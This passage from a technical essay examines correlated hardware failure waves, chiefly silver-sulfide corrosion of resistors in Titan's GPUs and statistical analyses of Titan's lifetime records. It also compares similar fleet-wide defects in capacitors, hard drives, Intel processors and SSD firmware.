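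A spare in a sealed, sulfur-free package should last much longer. KOA lists cardboard, rubber bands and rubber seals among the sources of sulfur, so the packaging has to be chosen carefully. But a cluster without maintenance has nobody to unpack and install spares, so they have to be in the racks from the start, exposed to the same air as the working nodes. If they also have the same resistors, they may fail soon after the nodes they are meant to replace, or even before they are switched on.

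### Why failures begin late and then bunch

Copper corrosion slows as the corroded layer thickens, but the ASHRAE study found that silver corrodes at a steady rate. The damage in each resistor therefore builds up steadily, with little effect until it reaches a threshold. Resistors of similar design in similar air will reach this threshold at similar ages.

Suppose a resistor fails when its layer of silver sulfide is 1.2 micrometers thick, and the layer grows by 0.3 micrometers a year on average. A typical resistor then lasts four years. Suppose also that growth rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percent, so about two thirds of the resistors are within 15 percent of the average. A resistor would have to corrode at twice the average rate to fail within two years, and practically none do. It would have to corrode a third faster than average to fail within three years,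 and 1.3 percent do.

The table compares this fleet with one that has a constant hazard and an average life of four years:

| Age in years | Failed so far, corrosion threshold | Failed so far, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 22% |
| 2 | 0% | 39% |
| 3 | 1% | 53% |
| 3.5 | 17% | 58% |
| 4 | 50% | 63% |
| 4.5 | 77% | 68% |
| 5 | 91% | 71% |

After three years, the corroding fleet looks far more reliable than the other one, but it loses 90 percent of its units over the next two years.

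The shared design and air determine when the wave of failures arrives, and differences between units determine the order in which they fail. If the air were half as corrosive, every age in the corrosion column would double. If growth rates varied twice as much, the wave would last longer and peak lower, with 13 percent of units failed after three years and 75 percent after five, but the first two years would still be almost free of failures.

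At the peak of its wave, Titan lost about 2 percent of its GPUs a month, compared with about 5.5 percent for the example fleet in the table just before age four. Titan's GPUs probably corroded at more varied rates, since some ran much hotter than others. But the pattern is similar. Titan had few failures at first, then its daily losses rose from 3 GPUs in February 2016 to 6 in July and about 11 by early fall.

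The resistors in Campbell and colleagues' chamber also failed in a bunched pattern. Their lifetimes fitted a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the lifetimes follow a bell curve, so failures are rare at first and then become common. At 80 °C, all of the smallest resistors failed, compared with 40 percent or less of the other sizes. Campbell and colleagues suspect this was due to differences in construction, such as the nickel layer. A board with several sizes could therefore fail because of its weakest type while its other resistors are in good condition.

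An owner could detect this kind of wave before it starts by cutting open a few working boards after a year or two and checking the resistors for corrosion. Campbell and colleagues found some silver sulfide even in resistors that had not failed. But the owner would have to know to look there, and at Titan nobody did until thousands of GPUs were at risk.

### Lead-free electronics and the rise in corrosion

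Titan's resistors failed several years after the industry learned about this problem. The 2009 white paper, by a committee that included Cray, responded to a recent rise in hardware failures at data centers with sulfurous air. The two main types of failure it names are corrosion of silver in small components and short circuits caused by copper sulfide that creeps across a circuit board.

Part of the rise may have come from rules against lead. The European Union's RoHS directive, which restricts hazardous substances in electronics, took effect in 2006, and manufacturers changed their materials to comply. Osterman, of the University of Maryland, writes that silver sulfide failures in chip resistors appear to be linked to this change. Muller, in *RoHS*, also points to smaller circuits and to growing sales in countries with sulfurous air. He works for Purafil, an air-filtration company, but the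 white paper likewise says that smaller parts are more vulnerable. These changes happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the rise the lead-free rules caused.

Standard laboratory tests may have missed the problem because they corroded copper more than silver. CALCE's *Corrosion Research* (2019), a newsletter from Osterman's research center, compared several tests and found that copper corroded more than three times as much as silver in all but one. In an IBM survey of 31 data centers with corrosion failures, however, silver typically corroded at least ten times as fast as copper. A part could therefore pass many of these tests with little exposure to the silver corrosion that would later destroy it.

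### Air-quality limits

Operators test how corrosive their air is by leaving small strips of copper and silver, called coupons, in the room for a month, then measuring the thickness of the corrosion in angstroms (Å, a ten-thousandth of a micrometer). In 2009, ASHRAE recommended a limit of 300 Å a month for both metals. Its 2011 guidelines, which Teradata quotes in its product documentation, lowered the limit for silver to 200 Å. The 2020 article and Supermicro's *General Data Center Environmental Specifications*, a server maker's requirements for its customers, also give limits of 300 Å for copper and 200 Å for silver.

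At 200 Å a month, a silver coupon would gain a corrosion layer 2.4 micrometers thick in ten years. CALCE gives 1,000 Å a month as typical of a moderately corrosive environment, which would produce 12 micrometers over the same period. The silver inside a resistor should corrode more slowly than a coupon because gas reaches it only through a narrow gap, so these figures can't be converted directly into a resistor's lifetime.

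IBM's survey gives reason to doubt that the limits guarantee safety. Of the 31 data centers with failures, 30 had copper corrosion below the limit of 300 Å a month. Silver corrosion was below ASHRAE's 2009 limit of 300 Å a month in eight of the 31, and below the present limit of 200 Å in four. Since the survey included only sites with failures, it can't show how often equipment fails in air that meets the limits. ASHRAE acknowledged this in 2009 and called for a random survey of data centers with and without failures.

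Pollution can suddenly enter data centers that save energy by cooling with outside air, so ASHRAE recommends that these sites monitor corrosion continuously. One type of sensor weighs the corrosion on a vibrating crystal, and another measures the rising resistance of a thin metal film. Either could warn a remote operator to close the air intakes. One purpose of ASHRAE's laboratory study was to find out whether more data centers could safely use outside air. The researchers concluded that sites with low corrosion could allow up to 70 percent humidity at 18 to 21 °C. But they had few measurements of pollutants inside data centers, so they based their gas mixtures on outdoor air.

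Oak Ridge now uses both clean air and better parts. *Large-Scale System Monitoring Experiences and Recommendations* (Ahlgren, Andersson and colleagues, 2018) reports that it monitors its air against ASHRAE's standards and requires sulfur-resistant materials in its suppliers' parts lists. Its purchasing rules also hold subcontractors liable for a system's full lifetime. Summit, Titan's successor, has anti-sulfur resistors. For a cluster that nobody will maintain, resistant parts are safer than relying on air filters, because chemical filters eventually fill up and someone has to replace them.

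## What do Titan's lifetime records show about age, heat and position?

Oak Ridge has published service histories for more than 30,000 GPUs that ran in Titan, and several teams of statisticians have analyzed them. The histories are strong evidence that GPUs in hotter positions failed sooner. They are weaker evidence of how long the GPUs would have lasted without replacements, because technicians removed thousands that were still working.

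### What the dataset contains

*GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* introduced the data in 2020. It combines inventories of Titan, which list the serial number of the GPU in each position, with logs of double-bit and off-the-bus errors from 2012 to 2019. The combined records show where each GPU sat, when it arrived and left, and which errors it produced. They cover more than 100,000 years of GPU running time. The paper's catalog entry gives this total in hours, which must be a mistake, since 18,688 GPUs running for six years add up to about 112,000 years.

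The dataset divides the GPUs into an old batch, first installed before January 1, 2016, and a new batch, installed later. The old batch has 19,319 GPUs, 631 more than Titan could hold at once, so it must include some early replacements. The new batch has roughly 11,000.

About 16 percent of Titan's GPUs changed position during their lifetimes, according to *The Economics of Spatial Coordination in Critical Infrastructure Investment* (Diamond and Gilbert, 2025). Most analyses assign each of these GPUs to the position where it spent the most time. This misstates how much heat some of them were exposed to, which probably makes the effect of position look weaker than it was.

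### Survival curves and censoring

A survival curve gives the share of units still working at each age. Drawing one for Titan's GPUs is harder because most of them left the record without failing. These GPUs are censored, meaning that only a minimum is known for their lifetimes.

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of Variational Inference for Lifetime Data with Spatial Correlations*, list five real GPUs from Titan, two of which failed. The last column below is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, the standard way to draw a survival curve from censored data:

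| Years in service | Outcome | GPUs under observation just before | Estimated survival afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | Censored | 5 | 100% |
| 3.15 | Failed | 4 | 75% |
| 3.68 | Censored | 3 | 75% |
| 4.00 | Failed | 2 | 37.5% |
| 5.91 | Censored | 1 | 37.5% |

The estimate changes only when a GPU fails. At 3.15 years, three of the four GPUs under observation survived, and at 4.00 years one of two did, so the estimate is 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5 percent. Leaving out the censored GPUs would give 0 percent, because the other two had both failed by 4.00 years. Counting the censored GPUs as survivors would give 60 percent, even though one of them left the record after five months.

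The method assumes that a censored GPU was as likely to fail later as the GPUs that stayed. Suppose instead that technicians removed the GPU at 3.68 years because it was about to fail, and that it would have failed at 3.8 years. The correct figure would then be 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 25 percent. With five GPUs, this one preventive removal would raise the estimate by half.

### Hotter positions failed sooner

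Titan had 200 cabinets in 8 rows and 25 columns. Each cabinet had three stacked cages, each cage had eight slots side by side, and each slot held four nodes. Cold air entered at the bottom, so the top cage was the hottest.

The Kaplan-Meier curves from 2020 show the best survival in the bottom cage and the worst in the top one. The blogger Sean Goedecke has since used these curves to argue that AI chips can last for many years. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* also fitted a Cox model, which estimates how much a GPU's position multiplies its hazard rate:

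h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard at age t in a reference position, x describes the GPU's actual position, and β measures the effect of the difference. The model makes no assumption about how h₀ changes with age, which is useful for a fleet that had few failures for two years and then a wave of them. The hazard was higher in the top cage than in the other two.

Min, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data*, measured position differently. In their model, a better position stretches a GPU's lifetime by a constant factor. Clark, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions*, used the same approach for off-the-bus failures alone. Both studies used only the old batch. Converting their coefficients into multiples of lifetime gives:

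| Comparison | Off-the-bus, Min and colleagues | Double-bit, Min and colleagues | Off-the-bus, Clark and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom cage vs. top | 1.95 | 1.77 | 1.91 |
| Middle cage vs. top | 1.31 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| First node in slot vs. last | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Second node in slot vs. last | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

A GPU in the bottom cage therefore took nearly twice as long to fail as one in the top cage. Heat is a plausible explanation, since about ten degrees of warming could shorten lifetimes this much under NIST's Arrhenius equation. But these models use position as a stand-in for temperature, so they can't separate the effect of heat from that of anything else that differed between cages.

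The cages differ much more in hazard than in lifetime. In the model that Min and colleagues fitted, the off-the-bus hazard grows with about the fourth power of age. GPUs in the bottom cage last about 1.95 times as long as those in the top cage, so at the same age a GPU in the top cage is about 28 times as likely to have an off-the-bus failure (1.95 to the fifth power). This helps explain why NVIDIA could predict failures so well from position and heat.

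The explanation for the difference between nodes is less convincing. The first two nodes in each slot had lifetimes about a quarter shorter than the last two, and both papers link this to cooling. But Min and colleagues write that the first two nodes sat below the others, while Clark and colleagues write that they sat above. The shorter lifetimes fit the general pattern of heat only if Clark and colleagues are right. The slot made little difference, although GPUs near the middle of a cage may have lasted slightly longer.

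### Failures bunched at about three and a half years

Of the 19,319 GPUs in the old batch, 1,127 had an off-the-bus failure, 3,093 had a double-bit failure and 15,099 were censored. Off-the-bus failures were most common at around 3.5 years. Double-bit failures had two peaks, the first at about the same age.

Off-the-bus failures look like wear-out, since their hazard in the fitted model is 16 times as high at four years as at two. For double-bit failures, Min and colleagues needed a mixture of two lifetime distributions. About 60 percent of GPUs follow a distribution in which the hazard rises even more steeply, roughly with the sixth power of age. The other 40 percent follow one in which fewer than 1 percent of GPUs would fail within six years, as calculated from the fitted values.

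Min and colleagues suggest that double-bit failures may have had two causes, one of them shared with off-the-bus failures. This is a more cautious reading than concluding that 40 percent of the GPUs had no defect. Preventive replacement could also explain why the records show a surge of failures followed by a large group of old GPUs that rarely failed, if technicians removed the GPUs closest to failure. Diamond and Gilbert found that failure rates eased at older ages, and they think this is probably because the most failure-prone GPUs had already gone.

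*SSH-Net* (Min, Wang and Chen, 2026) analyzed the same GPUs with a neural network that doesn't assume a particular shape for the hazard. It also found the highest risk in the top cage. For the three GPUs it examined most closely, off-the-bus failures were more likely relative to double-bit failures between about 2.5 and 3.5 years. The network predicted failures better than two rival networks did, but it was trained on some GPUs from the wave and tested on others, so this result doesn't show that it could have predicted the wave in 2014.

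The records also can't fully separate the effect of age from that of calendar date. Nearly all of the old batch entered service within a short period, so most of these GPUs reached an age of three and a half years in 2016. A change in the room's air that year could have produced a similar cluster of failures.

### Bad cabinets were bad for both kinds of failure

Some cabinets lost far more GPUs than others, even after allowing for cage, slot and node. An average cabinet had fewer than six off-the-bus failures, too few to estimate its reliability separately. Min and colleagues therefore used spatial random effects, which let each cabinet's estimate draw on its neighbors:

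log(lifetime) = average + effect of cage, slot and node + w + noise

Here w is a number for each cabinet, positive if its GPUs last longer than average. The model assumes that cabinets closer together have more similar values of w. The time to an off-the-bus failure was about 14 percent longer in a cabinet whose w was one standard deviation above average, compared with 95 percent longer in the bottom cage than in the top.

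Each cabinet has one w for off-the-bus failures and another for double-bit failures. The correlation between the two was 0.92, with a 95 percent interval from 0.83 to 0.95, so cabinets prone to one kind of failure were almost always prone to the other. The interval stops at 0.95 because Min and colleagues capped the correlation there to keep the computation stable.

This correlation would be expected if the same corroding resistors caused both errors, which the 2020 analysis had identified as typical signs of a failing resistor. But heat could also produce the correlation by worsening two unrelated defects. The correlation is also a poor guide to individual GPUs. Among these, the correlation between off-the-bus and double-bit lifetimes was only 0.21 and 0.24 in the two positions for which Min and colleagues calculated it, because most of the variation is between GPUs in the same cabinet.

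The map of bad cabinets suggests two sources of heat. Lifetimes were shorter in the rows near a wall, where air probably circulated less freely. Across the columns, lifetimes varied much more smoothly when Min and colleagues ordered the columns by network cabling. Titan's cables mostly skipped a column, connecting the first to the third and the third to the fifth. The scheduler tended to keep each job's nodes close together on the network, so cabinets that were neighbors on the network tended to be heavily loaded at the same times, even if they stood apart in the room.

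Clark and colleagues tested this idea by giving each cabinet two random effects, one for its place in the room and one for its place in the network. The data favored this model over one with only the room effect by about 170,000 to 1. The room probably mattered more than the network, but the evidence for this is weak, with a probability of 0.725. These results support the 2020 conclusion that reliability varied with the details of both cooling and job scheduling.

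None of these correlations measures the risk of a fleet-wide defect. In the model of Min and colleagues, the random effects describe only how a cabinet differs from the rest of Titan. A defect in every GPU shortens the average lifetime, which is a separate term in the model. The correlation between the random effects of the most distant cabinets is only about 0.002, but this doesn't show that their GPUs failed independently. For example, if every GPU had failed at exactly 3.5 years, there would have been no spatial correlation.

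### Thousands of GPUs left before they could fail

Preventive replacement was common enough to affect the survival curves substantially. If Oak Ridge's 11,000 or so new modules all replaced old GPUs, including all 4,220 with a recorded failure, then Oak Ridge removed about 6,800 GPUs that had no recorded failure, or 45 percent of the censored units in the old batch. The true number could be higher, because Diamond and Gilbert found that operators kept some GPUs that had failed. But Titan's GPUs also failed in ways that the dataset doesn't record, so some of the 6,800 may have been broken.

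Suppose, as a rough calculation, that 4,220 of 18,688 old GPUs fail and another 6,780 are removed while still working, with failures and removals evenly mixed over time. The Kaplan-Meier method would then estimate that 71 percent of GPUs survive the period. If every removed GPU had been about to fail, the correct figure would be 41 percent. NVIDIA chose to remove GPUs that were more likely to fail than the rest, so survival without replacements would probably have been somewhere between these figures. The exact figure depends on how many of the removed GPUs would have failed, which is unknown because technicians removed them first.

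The published models don't correct for this:

- Min and colleagues sort GPUs into off-the-bus failures, double-bit failures and censored units. They treat a GPU that technicians removed in 2017 like one that was still running when Titan shut down in 2019.
- Clark and colleagues assume outright that censoring times don't depend on a GPU's location. This can't be right for Titan, because NVIDIA's predictions used location. They also count double-bit failures as censored, which is why their censoring rate is 94 percent. Their curves therefore give the chance of avoiding an off-the-bus failure, which is much higher than the chance of still working.
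- Wang, Hong and colleagues also count double-bit failures as censored, so the GPU censored at 3.68 years in the five-unit example may in fact have failed. Their main interest was in faster computation.
- *SSH-Net* uses the same three categories as Min and colleagues. Its accuracy scores give extra weight to some GPUs to compensate for censoring, but the weights don't take position into account.

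The files released with *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* use the same two errors to classify a GPU as dead. They have no separate label for GPUs that technicians removed because of a prediction, but Oak Ridge National Laboratory describes one field that marks a GPU's permanent removal and another that gives the reason. An analyst could use these fields to find GPUs removed before the shutdown without a fatal error, then draw one survival curve counting them as censored and another counting them as failed. The gap between the curves would measure the uncertainty better than the narrow confidence bands in the published figures.

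The comparisons between positions are more reliable than the overall survival curves. A model that includes cage and cabinet accounts for technicians removing more GPUs from hot places, but not for their choosing the worst GPUs within each place. Replacements were most common in the top cage, so its curve probably overstates survival the most, and the real difference between the cages may have been larger than estimated.

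Only Diamond and Gilbert model replacement as a decision. They found that a GPU was more likely to be replaced if another in its cage had been replaced in the previous quarter, and they interpret this as deliberate coordination by the operators. But technicians working through NVIDIA's list of hot positions could have produced the same pattern without coordinating. Diamond and Gilbert say they exclude the mass replacements of late 2016 and 2017, but their sample appears to include them, since it covers 13 consecutive quarters from November 2015 to November 2018.

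### Heat set the order, and the defect caused the wave

Position can explain why one GPU failed before another, but not why thousands failed within two years. The top cages were already the hottest during the two quiet years, when Tiwari and colleagues also found differences between positions. Heat alone could have caused the wave only if the whole room had become much hotter in 2015, and there is no report that it did.

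The new batch is a natural test of whether the defect caused the failures, because its GPUs ran in the same cabinets under the same workload. Very few of them failed. Min and colleagues left the new batch out of their analysis partly because most cabinets had no new-batch failures. If those failures were spread randomly across the 200 cabinets, there were fewer than about 140 in total.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new GPUs were young. None could have run for more than three years and seven months before the shutdown, and one installed in early 2017 ran for about two and a half years. At that age, the old batch had barely begun to fail. If 11 percent of the old GPUs failed within 3.5 years (half of the batch's recorded failures), and cumulative hazard grew with the fifth to seventh power of age, then only 1 to 2 percent would have failed within 2.5 years. A new batch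 of 11,000 with the same defect would have had roughly 100 to 200 failures by that age, so a count below 140 doesn't rule the defect out.

The count does suggest that the new GPUs were more reliable than Zimmer and colleagues assumed when they redesigned the scheduler. At their assumed rate of one failure a day, the new GPUs would have had about 760 failures between July 2017 and the shutdown, or nearly four per cabinet, and almost every cabinet would have had at least one.

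The best evidence for the defect is still the silver sulfide found inside the old resistors. The lifetime records add an estimate of how much longer GPUs lasted in cooler positions. If GPUs in the top cage typically failed at 3.5 years, the fitted models imply that those in the cooler bottom cage would have failed at 6 to 7 years, around the time Titan shut down. Better cooling would therefore have delayed the wave by a few years without preventing it, although this estimate extrapolates to ages that few of Titan's GPUs reached.

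## Which other fleets have had defects that struck many machines at once?

Shared defects have also disabled large numbers of desktop computers, laptops, hard drives and network devices. In some cases a material broke down, as in Titan's resistors and solder. In others a circuit degraded with use, or firmware (the software built into a device) failed after a fixed number of hours.

| Part | Cause | When failures rose | Share of units |
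|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitors in Dell desktops, 2003–2005 | Material | Within about three years | 22% of motherboards replaced |
| Solder in NVIDIA notebook chips, 2008 | Material | Unclear | No reliable figure |
| Seagate 3 TB hard drives at Backblaze | Not established | Second and third years | About 75% failed or failing |
| Clock output of Intel's Atom C2000 | Circuit | Third year, by forecast | No reliable figure |
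| Intel's 13th and 14th generation desktop processors | Circuit | Within two years | No reliable figure |
| Solid-state drives sold by HPE and others | Firmware | 32,768 or 40,000 hours | Every drive without the fix |

These defects differ in two ways that matter to a cluster without maintenance. A remote operator could have prevented some of them with software, and some do no harm to a spare that is switched off.

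### Capacitors in Dell's desktops

Capacitors made with a bad chemical recipe reached many makers of computers and televisions, according to The Tech's *Dell hid a plague of faulty capacitors, documents reveal* (2010), a New York Times article about documents from a lawsuit. Capacitors steady the voltage on a circuit board, and a Dell desktop of the early 2000s had up to 20 of them. The faulty ones bulged when they became too hot, and the machine then malfunctioned or died.

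The usual explanation for the bulging is that the electrolyte, the conducting liquid inside, had too much water and too little stabilizer, so it reacted and gave off hydrogen. Dell's capacitors may have had a different fault, since Dell blamed a manufacturing problem at Nichicon, a well-regarded supplier.

Between May 2003 and July 2005, Dell shipped 11.8 million computers that were at risk of failure. It replaced the motherboards in 22 percent of the 21 million OptiPlex desktops it sold from 2003 to 2005, or about 4.6 million. If all the computers at risk were OptiPlexes and all the replacements went to them, Dell replaced 39 percent of the boards at risk. As with Titan, the number of replacements isn't the number of failures, because Dell replaced working boards for some customers who had bought many computers and seen many fail. Other customers had to wait until a computer broke.

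Even with its own failure reports, Dell had trouble predicting how many of its computers would fail. In June 2004 it expected customers to complain about at least 12 percent of one model, the SX270, within three years. By September it had raised this minimum to 45 percent and thought the figure could reach 97 percent. A spokesman later said that the percentages were theoretical maximums, well above the actual failure rates.

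Incident rates also varied between customers. New York City reported incidents with 20.2 percent of a batch of 5,000 computers, and Microsoft with 11 percent of 2,800. Dell says the failure rate depended on the customer's environment and the number of Nichicon capacitors on the board.

Dell spent three years working out which capacitors were bad, and kept receiving faulty ones during that time. It eventually stopped using Nichicon's capacitors, extended its warranties to January 2008, and set aside $300 million for repairs and replacements. No software could have helped, and an owner who bought spare boards during those three years could easily have bought ones with the same defect.

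### Cracked solder in NVIDIA's notebook chips

A GPU chip connects to its base through tiny bumps of solder. The chip and the base expand by different amounts as they warm up, which strains the bumps. A glue-like filling called underfill, between the chip and the base, helps hold them together, as a US appeals court explains in *In re NVIDIA Corp. Securities Litigation* (2014).

Investors who sued NVIDIA alleged that the company had caused the defect while fixing another one. According to the trial court's summary of their case in *In re Nvidia Corporation Securities Litigation* (N.D. Cal. 2011), NVIDIA switched to a softer solder with more lead after some solder bumps cracked in pressure tests. It kept the old solder paste, which responded differently to heat, and the investors blamed this mismatch for new cracks. They said that engineers at the computer maker HP had seen cracked bumps and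 identified the cause of the failures by the summer of 2007.

In July 2008, NVIDIA admitted only that certain notebook chips were failing at higher than normal rates because of a "weak die/packaging material set", meaning the materials that join the chip to its base. It said it had not seen abnormal failure rates outside certain notebooks. NVIDIA recorded a charge of $196 million for repairs and replacements.

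Notebooks warm up and cool down often, which may be why they failed first. If so, this kind of defect would cause fewer failures in a cluster that runs at a steady temperature, and almost none in switched-off spares. But the chips in a training cluster also cool whenever a job stops, and in an unmaintained cluster jobs would stop more and more often as parts failed.

### Hard drives that failed in their third year

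Backblaze's experience with one model of hard drive is the closest parallel to Titan, because the company recorded what happened to the whole group. Floods in Thailand made its usual drives scarce in late 2011, so the company bought as many Seagate 3-terabyte drives as it could find and deployed 4,829 of them from January 2012. Backblaze's *CSI* gives their failure rates as 2.7 percent in 2012, 5.4 percent in 2013 and 47.2 percent in 2014. The 2014 rate was almost nine times what a forecast based on the 2013 rate would have predicted.

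The first sign of trouble came in May 2013, when 27 drives failed, about 0.5 percent of those in service. That summer, technicians replaced failed drives in three storage units and tried to rebuild the data, but more drives failed each time. They then removed and tested all the drives in the three units. About half failed a short test, and about half of the rest failed a longer one. So roughly three quarters of these drives were faulty, while the company's failure rate for the model was still about 5 percent a year.

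By March 31, 2015, 1,423 drives had failed, or 29.5 percent of those deployed. The 47.2 percent for 2014 is higher because it is an annual rate among the shrinking number of drives still running. Backblaze had also removed more than 2,500 drives that had not failed, because they shared a storage unit with one that had. Nearly 75 percent of these failed a test after removal. Adding those that failed the test to the 1,423 suggests that 75 to 80 percent of the drives had failed or were failing. The estimate is a range because the article gives the number of drives deployed as both 4,829 and 4,190.

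Nobody has done the same calculation for Titan, because nobody has published a test of the still-working GPUs that technicians removed. At Backblaze, an analyst who counted the removed drives as healthy would have missed more than half of the bad ones. However, a drive that fails a demanding test might still have worked for months.

The cause remains unknown. Backblaze ruled out its storage units, because 2,511 drives from another manufacturer, HGST, ran in the same model of unit and only 4.1 percent had failed by March 2015. Staff had taken some of the Seagate drives out of external cases, but the drives sold as internal ones also failed at very high rates. That left the drives themselves, which went into production around the time of the floods. Backblaze suggests the floods may have affected their quality. The episode ended when Backblaze removed the last of these drives in 2015.

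DSHR's Blog (2015) used this case to criticize a paper's calculation that certain disk arrays could reach 99.999 percent reliability. The paper took its failure rates from Backblaze's 2013 data and apparently treated failures as independent. The blog argues that a wave like the one in 2014 would invalidate the result. The criticism is fair, since the defect had hardly begun to show in 2013.

### A clock circuit that wears out

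Digital circuits need a clock signal, a regular pulse that keeps their parts in step. In late November 2016, the network equipment maker Cisco learned how many of its products had a component whose clock signal degraded over time. It warned customers on February 2, 2017 (Hutcheson, *Cisco - Issue with Clock Signal Component*, 2017).

Cisco told customers in *Clock Signal Component Issue* to expect failures to begin after about 18 months of operation and to become noticeably more common in the third year. A device stops working when the component fails, and it cannot be restarted or recovered. There are no warning signs, and running time is the only indicator of risk.

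Cisco refused to name the supplier, but the evidence points to Intel. In January 2017, Intel added a warning to its specifications for the Atom C2000 processor that two of the chip's clock outputs might stop working, after which the system could no longer start. The server hardware site ServeTheHome reprinted the warning. Dell, HP, Supermicro and others used the same chip, according to iTnews' *Dying Intel Atom processors take out network equipment*, and the storage company Synology confirmed that Intel had notified it.

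Cisco was warning of a wave of failures more than reporting one. Its products were performing normally when it issued the warning, and it declined to give a failure rate. It offered to replace affected products before they failed if they were under warranty or a service contract, giving priority to those that had run the longest. Customers had to install the replacements themselves. Intel's finance chief called the permanent remedy a minor design fix, but it required changing the hardware.

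An unmaintained cluster could not have made that change. It could have kept spares, because Cisco counts only the time that a device is powered on, so a spare switch that had been off for five years would still have its full life left. Titan's resistors were different, because sulfur can attack a board even when it is switched off. An owner who doesn't know which kind of defect a part has can't assume that a spare won't degrade while it is switched off.

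### Intel processors damaged by high voltage

Intel's 13th generation desktop processors went on sale in late 2022, and by 2024 many owners of 13th and 14th generation chips were reporting crashes. The problem was again in a clock circuit, as Intel's Hannaford explains in *Intel Core 13th and 14th Gen Desktop Instability Root Cause Update*. The circuit ages quickly at high voltage and temperature. Aging changes the length of each clock pulse, and the processor then needs a higher minimum voltage to work reliably. When it doesn't get that voltage, programs crash.

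Intel found four ways in which processors received too much voltage or ran too hard while hot:

- Some motherboards supplied more power than Intel recommended.
- A fault in the processor's microcode, its internal control software, let some models run at high speed even when they were hot.
- Another microcode fault requested high voltages too often and for too long.
- Microcode and motherboard software also requested high voltages when the processor was idle or lightly loaded.

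Intel extended its warranty and released recommended power settings in May 2024, followed by microcode updates in June and August. A later update combined them and corrected the voltage during idle periods. Intel found no meaningful loss of speed when it tested the later update.

A remote operator could have installed all of these changes. They prevent further damage, but a change to voltage settings can't restore a circuit that has already aged, so the timing of the update matters a great deal. As with Titan's GPUs, leaving a processor idle didn't protect it, so a spare would have been safe only if it was switched off.

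### Solid-state drives that stop at a fixed hour

The most closely synchronized failures come from firmware defects that trigger after a set number of operating hours. In November 2019, HPE, a server maker, learned from a supplier that certain solid-state drives would fail at 32,768 hours of operation, or 3 years, 270 days and 8 hours. HPE warned customers that neither the drive nor its data could be recovered afterward (StorageNewsletter, *HPE Firmware to Fix SSD Failure*, 2019). Drives that entered service at the same time would probably fail almost together.

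The number 32,768 is a strong clue to the cause. A 16-bit counter stores a number as 16 binary digits, which allows 2¹⁶, or 65,536, different values. If the firmware must also represent negative numbers, it uses half of the values for them, and the counter runs from −32,768 to 32,767. When it reaches the top, the next hour changes every digit:

0111 1111 1111 1111 = 32,767

1000 0000 0000 0000 = −32,768

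The drive now appears to have run for a large negative number of hours. If the firmware uses that number to find a place in a log, for example, it will try to read a place that doesn't exist. HPE hasn't published the cause, but in *Gospel according to HPE* (2019), The Register also suspected an integer counter, and the drives are very unlikely to have failed at exactly this hour for another reason.

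In February 2020, HPE learned of a separate defect, with a different cause, that disabled drives at 40,000 hours, about four and a half years. Cisco, which sold the same drives, describes an error in a check on an index, a number that marks a position in a list. The index could correctly reach N + 1, but the check allowed values only up to N. After 40,000 hours the index reached its highest value, the firmware rejected it, and the drive reported 0 gigabytes of storage. The technology site The Stack quotes a Dell advisory that describes the same mistake in the index of a circular buffer, a list that starts again from the beginning when it is full.

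Firmware updates prevented both failures if owners installed them in time. HPE warned customers about the 40,000-hour defect in March 2020, according to The Stack, and expected almost none of its drives to reach that age before October, so most customers had at least six months to act. Many evidently missed the warning. Berendt, a system administrator, wrote that the bug had hit one of his company's data centers and that the drives in a second would soon reach the same age.

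Other drives have had similar defects at other ages. HPE warned that some could lose access to their data at 70,000 hours, or eight years, and said the problem was unrelated to the earlier two. Cisco found that another model stopped responding at 28,224 hours because its firmware overran a block of memory. Turning the power off and on restored the drive for 1,008 hours, or six weeks, before it stopped again. Since 28,224 is exactly 28 times 1,008, the firmware probably adds something to that memory every six weeks. An unmaintained cluster could tolerate this fault indefinitely if it could power-cycle its drives on a schedule.

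### Why drives installed together defeat redundancy

Storage systems protect data by spreading it over several drives, so that the system can rebuild the contents of a failed drive from the others. Suppose a group of 12 drives can survive the loss of any two, and rebuilding takes one day. Suppose also that drives fail independently at 2 percent a year. After one drive fails, the chance that two of the other 11 fail within the next day is

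(11 × 10 / 2) × (0.02 / 365)² ≈ 0.00000017

or about one in 6 million. If all 12 drives started on the same day and will stop at 32,768 hours, the chance is 100 percent. Copying the data to a second group doesn't help if that group is the same age.

Something like this probably happened to Hacker News, a technology forum, in July 2022. Its main server failed, and the backup server failed within hours. The site's moderator, dang, argued that wear couldn't explain the timing, because the main server wrote far more data than the backup. The two servers had been set up at the same time, possibly with the same model of drive, so both could have reached 40,000 hours on the same day. This explanation fits the facts well, but nobody has confirmed it. The site recovered because it had another backup of its data.

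Staggering the ages of the drives helps if someone replaces them. If the 12 drives started a week apart, one would fail each week, and a technician could replace it long before the next failure. If nobody replaced them, the group would lose its data when the third drive failed, two weeks after the first. Installed spares would extend this time only if they had been switched off, because an idle spare that is switched on accumulates hours too.

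Mixing drive models from different suppliers is safer, since a firmware error in one is unlikely to appear in another after the same number of hours. Different brands don't guarantee different drives, because HPE, Dell and Cisco all sold drives with the 40,000-hour defect.

### How common are failure waves?

These cases show that failure waves happen, but not how often. A fleet that runs for six years without major trouble rarely attracts a news story or a lawsuit, so a list of famous failures leaves out most of the fleets needed for comparison.

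For example, suppose there are 1,000 large fleets. If 20 of them have a failure wave and half of those waves become public, the public record contains ten waves. It also contains ten if 200 fleets have waves and only 5 percent of those become public. A reader who sees only the ten waves can't tell whether the true rate is 2 percent or 20 percent.

Many waves probably stay hidden. Dell told employees in internal presentations not to raise the capacitor problem with customers and to "emphasize uncertainty". Cisco wouldn't give a failure rate for its clock component or say how many customers it affected. Titan is unusually well documented partly because it belonged to a public laboratory that reports to the government each year. But a single defect can produce several public stories when many companies sell the same part, which makes waves look more common than they are.

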